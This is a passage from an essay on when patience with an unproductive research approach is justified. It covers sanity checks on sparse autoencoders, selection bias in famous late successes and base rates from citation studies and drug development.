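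A later and more basic worry is that an autoencoder can reconstruct data fairly well without finding the features that produced it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but nobody has a list of their true features to check against.

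The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026) argues that the positive and negative results on classification may be compatible, because the studies used different classifiers, baselines and ways of combining information across a text. In the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, the autoencoders' apparent advantage from combining information across a text shrank considerably when the simpler probes could do something similar. The survey calls for a study that holds the model, data and tuning effort fixed. For now, the hope that sparse autoencoders would be the main tool of interpretability looks unlikely to come true, but whether they are useful for exploration remains an open question.

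### Why remembered successes mislead

People who argue for patience with an unproductive approach often cite neural networks or mRNA, but rarely diamond mechanosynthesis, because most people have never heard of it. Soares's list of successful theorists has the same selection bias.

This can make late success look far more common than it is. For example, if 50 out of 1,000 approaches succeed after 20 years without results, and the public hears about 80% of the successes and 2% of the failures, it hears of 40 successes and 19 failures. Late success then seems to happen about two thirds of the time, although the true rate is 5%.

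Famous late successes show that an approach can succeed after a long wait. But nearly all failed approaches also had long waits, because they never produced a first result.

A late success may not reward the people who waited. Hooker gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he couldn't get precise enough parts. Others rediscovered his main ideas about a century later, so anyone who had invested in his workshop would have lost money despite being right about computing.

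### Base rates

A better estimate would start with a list of approaches made before anyone knew which would succeed. Good lists of this kind are rare, and most of the available statistics measure related but different things.

In 2015 Qing Ke and colleagues published a study of "sleeping beauties", scientific papers that attract little notice for years and then many citations. For each of about 22 million papers, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year. They then measured how far the paper fell below the line each year, dividing by that year's citations so that long neglect counted for more. The scores showed no sharp boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. A well-known example is Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics, which became heavily cited only decades later.

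The study shows that delayed recognition isn't exceptional. It doesn't give the chance that a neglected paper will be recognised, because papers that nobody ever cites all score zero, whatever their merits. It also measures citations rather than practical results.

Drug development has better records, because companies have to register most trials before they know the results. Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo estimated in 2019 that about 14% of drug programmes that begin testing in people eventually win approval. The figure was about 3% for cancer and 33% for vaccines against infectious diseases. These rates are useful starting points for estimating a particular drug's chances, but they leave out drugs that failed in the laboratory or in animals. They also count individual products, and an approach can produce many. If 20 products each had an independent 10% chance, at least one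 would succeed 88% of the time. But products based on the same approach aren't independent, because if all 20 need mRNA to enter cells safely and it can't, all 20 will fail.

In 2003, Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues addressed the question more directly by following up 101 papers, published in leading scientific journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a new treatment or other medical use. About twenty years later, 27 of the ideas had reached a randomised trial, five had led to a licensed product, and only one of those was in wide use. This is a success rate of about 5% in twenty years for promising medical ideas, but it is weaker evidence about other fields or about ideas that have already gone twenty years without success. mRNA medicine would have failed the same test, because it had no licensed product twenty years after Wolff's mouse experiment.
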